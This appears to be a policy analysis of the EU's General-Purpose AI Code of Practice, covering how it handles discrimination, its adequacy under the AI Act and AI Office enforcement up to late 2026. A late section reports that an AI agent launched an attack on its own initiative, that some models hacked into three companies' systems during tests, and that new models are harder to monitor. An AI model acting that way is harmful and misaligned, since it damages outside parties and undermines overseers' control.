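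In the third draft, discrimination appeared under the heading "Other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks". Providers had to assess discrimination only if they selected it as "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation". A provider that decided biased rankings were not a systemic risk could release its model without testing for them under this part of the Code. Google and Microsoft had asked national governments for this change in identical words.

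The case for the change depends on the Act's definition of a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Much weaker models can also rank job applicants unfairly. The second draft may have strengthened this argument by attributing discrimination to a model's tendencies rather than its capabilities. The Act also has separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, which place duties on the company that makes the software.

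The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, objected on 18 March 2025. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the same definition expressly includes negative effects on fundamental rights, and that Recital 110 mentions both discrimination and privacy. In April, 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EU's Code* (2025) added that such risks are linked to how developers train and fine-tune a model, and warned that the omission could mislead providers about their duties under the Act.

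CDT and the letter's signatories have the better argument about the compulsory list. A recital cannot override the definition, and ordinary bias in a weak model would not meet that definition. But the most capable models can make more decisions in more products, which makes large-scale discrimination more likely. The rules for high-risk uses do not solve this problem, because the maker of the recruitment software may be unable to correct a bias that comes from the model's training. Shrishak had made the same point about faulty models in general.

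In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society organisations said that, in practice, outside assessors would examine only the risks that the provider had identified. They also said providers could argue that they did not have to inform companies building on their models about optional risks they had not selected. The signatories thought the Code would be a poor model for later technical standards, and cited an MLex report that EU legislators had expressed "great concern". Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* objected more broadly that the draft treated human rights as optional.

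The final text partly addressed these critics' concerns. Discrimination did not return to the compulsory list, but when providers look for further risks, they must now consider five types, including risks to fundamental rights. ALLAI, which took part in the drafting, had pressed for health, safety and fundamental rights to be central to this chapter, according to its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

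The provider of the recruitment model would therefore have to consider whether discrimination could be a systemic risk, and describe in its report to the AI Office how it identified its risks. If it concluded that the risk was not systemic, the safety chapter would still not require it to test the model for bias.

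## Whether the final Code meets the Act, and its enforcement since July 2025

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and then had about three weeks to decide, together with the AI Board, whether the Code satisfied the Act. Shrishak is not known to have assessed the final Code or the AI Office's enforcement of it. The closest known comment is a Bluesky post of 18 July, in which Shrishak (2025) called Article 53(4) "the relevant part of the law". That provision lets providers show compliance with or without a code. Meta announced the same day that it would not sign the Code. Shrishak may have meant that refusing to sign leaves the legal duties in place, but the post mentions neither Meta nor the Code.

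### The adequacy finding

Article 56 requires the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, to aim for a code that covers "at least" the duties in Articles 53 and 55. They must then assess whether it does and publish the result. The article also lists matters that a code should deal with, including how providers keep their documentation up to date, how detailed their public summaries of training content should be, which types of systemic risk exist, and how providers should assess and manage those risks.

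The Board and the Commission approved the Code in the last days before providers' duties began on 2 August, according to *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*, a post by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that had taken part in the drafting. The law firm Covington (2025) expected the Commission to then adopt an implementing act, which would give the Code general validity in the EU. In September 2026, the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still mentioned only the finding that the Code is "an adequate voluntary tool".

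The Commission's short explanation on that page matches the transparency and copyright chapters to Article 53 and the safety and security chapter to Article 55. One item on Article 56's list, the level of detail for training summaries, is missing from the three chapters because the Commission set it out in a separate template. A strict reader could count this as a gap, but it doesn't harm providers, since the Commission wrote the template and will judge their summaries.

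Neither body was detached from the process. The AI Office had organised the drafting, and member states represented on the Board had taken part. A negative finding would also have left the Commission to write common rules within days. The finding may still be correct, but these circumstances are a reason to compare the Code with the Act independently.

### What signing gives a company

By September 2026, 21 providers had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and European developers such as Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories.

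Signatories get a simpler way to prove compliance with the AI Act. In its questions and answers for providers, the European Commission promised to focus enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, which should make the Commission's demands more predictable and reduce paperwork. It also promised that for the first year the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and would not "reproach them for violating the AI Act". Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

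The good-faith promise went further than the Act's own delay of fines. The duties were already law, but the AI Office said in advance that it would not treat a signatory's unfinished commitments as breaches. Barry Scannell and Leo Moore, partners at the law firm William Fry, drew attention to this arrangement, and the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI guide 'leaves key questions unresolved'* reported their concerns under the heading "Two-tier system". A year's leniency was reasonable in exchange for getting most of the large developers to sign, but it meant that nobody could tell from the first year whether the Code worked.

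### Whether the Code covers too little or too much

The most serious possible gap concerns threats to fundamental rights, which the Act expressly includes in its definition of systemic risk. Under the Code, signatories with systemic-risk models must consider these threats but may conclude that none is systemic, while they must treat four other risks as systemic. Defenders of the adequacy finding can reply that the Code covers the duty in Article 55, because it requires these providers to look for such threats and the Act does not specify which risks every model poses. That is probably enough to pass the test in Article 56, which does not say how demanding the coverage must be.

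Shortly before enforcement began, the Commission weakened this defence by naming "threats to fundamental rights" as a systemic risk alongside the four compulsory ones, in a description of the rules reported by Fortune (2026). If the AI Office later objects that a signatory overlooked discrimination, the company can answer that it followed a procedure the Commission had found adequate.

A later change in the law also weakened the argument that the Act deals with discrimination elsewhere, in its rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed those rules to 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Until then, makers of recruitment software have no duty under those rules to check it for bias, though employers must still obey anti-discrimination law.

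The Code does not include a check on datasets from third parties, but this is less clearly a failure to cover the Act's requirements. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rightsholders' opt-outs, but does not mention data that other companies collected.

Industry made the opposite complaint. Euronews reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The trade association CCIA Europe had called the Code's burden disproportionate. An April 2025 article on Verfassungsblog had warned of overreach, but in the third draft, not the final text.

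The European Commission answered that the Code "does not impose obligations" or extend existing ones. This is formally true, since no company has to sign. But a company that signs can expect the AI Office to check whether it follows the Code, so every commitment matters in practice.

The rule on outside evaluators illustrates the critics' point. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluations and adversarial testing. Independent external testing appears only in a recital, which recommends it "as appropriate". The Code requires it by default, with exceptions. The Commission could defend this as an interpretation of "state of the art", though a generous one. The claim that the Code adds nothing is too strong.

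However, adding duties would not make the Code inadequate, because the words "at least" in Article 56 set a minimum and no maximum. A provider that thinks the Code requires too much can prove its compliance in another way, as Meta chose to do. The critics' objection that the Code has gaps therefore matters more for the legal test, though the Code probably passes it.

There is also a case for the Code even if it is incomplete. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), published six days after the final text, suggested that the Code could serve as a regulatory benchmark even if some companies refused to sign. The AI Office needs a standard for judging whether Meta's own methods are adequate, and the text of Articles 53 and 55 offers little guidance. Chatham House found that governments elsewhere could learn from the EU's rules, at a time when many were moving away from binding regulation.

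interface's *From Code to Compliance*, a brief from a European think tank, called the Code the first major effort to turn general principles of AI safety into enforceable measures. It added that success would depend on the political will and institutional capacity to enforce them. A benchmark can also spread the Code's weaknesses, because a non-signatory has no reason to test for risks that signatories may skip. But the AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so it can correct omissions once it has seen how providers use their discretion.

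### Shrishak on weak regulators

Before the Act became law, Shrishak was concerned about whether regulators could enforce it. In a Euractiv article written during the negotiations, he asked readers to imagine being a key regulator for the world's first cross-sectoral AI law, with scarce resources and little freedom to act. He urged the negotiators to strengthen the regulators and warned that enforcement would otherwise be a struggle.

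He was more specific in ICCL's July 2024 submission to the Irish government. He wrote that Ireland was losing credibility because of its "lethargic enforcement" of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He wanted existing product regulators to enforce the AI Act for the products they already supervised. He wanted a central body, such as the Data Protection Commission, to handle prohibited systems and most other high-risk ones, and to employ enough technical experts to help the other regulators.

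Shrishak also wanted regulators to have an "investigative and sceptical" culture. He recommended that staff for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision, should not come from the enforcement unit. This would stop a regulator from reducing its investigations to help companies bring products to market.

A year later the government still had not said which authority would enforce the Act's prohibitions. On 3 July 2025 Shrishak wrote to the enterprise minister, Peter Burke, that ICCL had acquired material indicating that TikTok's recommender systems harmed children in ways the Act prohibits, but had nowhere to send a complaint. He also reminded Burke that the Act requires states to give these authorities adequate money, staff and infrastructure. In October he wrote on Bluesky that Ireland, like other member states, had yet to empower the relevant regulators.

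That month ICCL's executive director, Joe O'Brien, told a committee of the Irish parliament that the planned national AI office should be independent, with its own budget and commissioner. The office was then inside the enterprise department, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI office should be independent* (2025). The Irish Times (2026) reported that Ireland had 15 competent authorities by August 2026. Ireland had therefore adopted the distributed part of Shrishak's proposal, though the number of authorities is little indication of their resources.

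All these Irish texts concern national authorities, which enforce the prohibitions and most of the rules on high-risk systems. They are not about the Code, which is the AI Office's responsibility. ICCL's work on the AI Office's scientific panel was more relevant to the Code. In a September 2024 letter to the Commission, ICCL warned that AI companies had invested heavily in academia as an indirect way of influencing regulators.

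Shrishak's general tests still apply to the AI Office. ICCL objected to an Irish AI office inside the department responsible for enterprise, and the EU's AI Office has a similar problem because it is part of a Commission that also promotes investment in AI. Shrishak is not known to have drawn this comparison. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) accused the Commission of relying on the views of American technology executives. They cited statements about "AGI" and "superintelligence" by the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. More than 200 scientists and scholars had asked her to retract them. This is evidence about the Commission's leadership, but it does not show that executives influence the AI Office's decisions on particular models.

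### The AI Office since August 2026

Before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office depended on companies' cooperation. In spring 2026 OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while the Commission was still seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to carry out cyberattacks worried officials. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to the IAPP, a Commission spokesperson said that once the enforcement powers started in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if it needed it. Both companies had signed the Code, so signing it had not guaranteed that the AI Office could examine a model when it wanted to.

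In late July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had carried out an attack on its own initiative. Days later, Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Reuters reported that Commission officials said both providers had told them about the incidents before making them public (Foo, 2026). Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents, and on this evidence both did so promptly.

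The AI Office's powers took effect on 2 August, and the Commission can now fine a provider for breaking the rules or for giving incorrect answers to a formal request. On 26 August, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. This was its first regulatory move under the Act. More companies received requests than have signed the Code, so at least some recipients are not signatories.

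In November the Commission followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised these questions from a report by the news outlet Rapporteur. If the Commission still needed to ask the first two questions, which are basic, almost four months after the companies' first briefings, either the briefings had left out important facts or there had been further incidents.

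Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined two MEPs and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell in an open letter to EU leaders. They asked the Commission to go beyond requesting information and use the rest of its powers, which include evaluating models, fining companies and removing models from the market. The Commission is not known to have fined a provider of a general-purpose model by early December 2026. Four months is not long for a regulator that must gather evidence before it can impose a penalty, and a hasty decision could fail in court. But the incidents involved cyberattacks and loss of control, both of which the Code requires signatories with systemic-risk models to assess, so the AI Office had an obvious reason to run its own evaluations.

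The letter's signatories also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify those declarations, for example on computing power and test results. Shrishak made a similar complaint about self-assessment in 2023. Information requests do not solve the problem, because the answers still come from the provider.

To check the answers of more than 30 companies and test some of their models itself, the AI Office will need many engineers of the kind those companies also want to hire. Pour Demain found the Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In an article carried by the European Business Review, an MEP who had worked on the Act asked for more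 than 200 people in two of the Office's units by the end of the following year. Both figures come from people who want strict enforcement, and neither measures how well the present staff perform.
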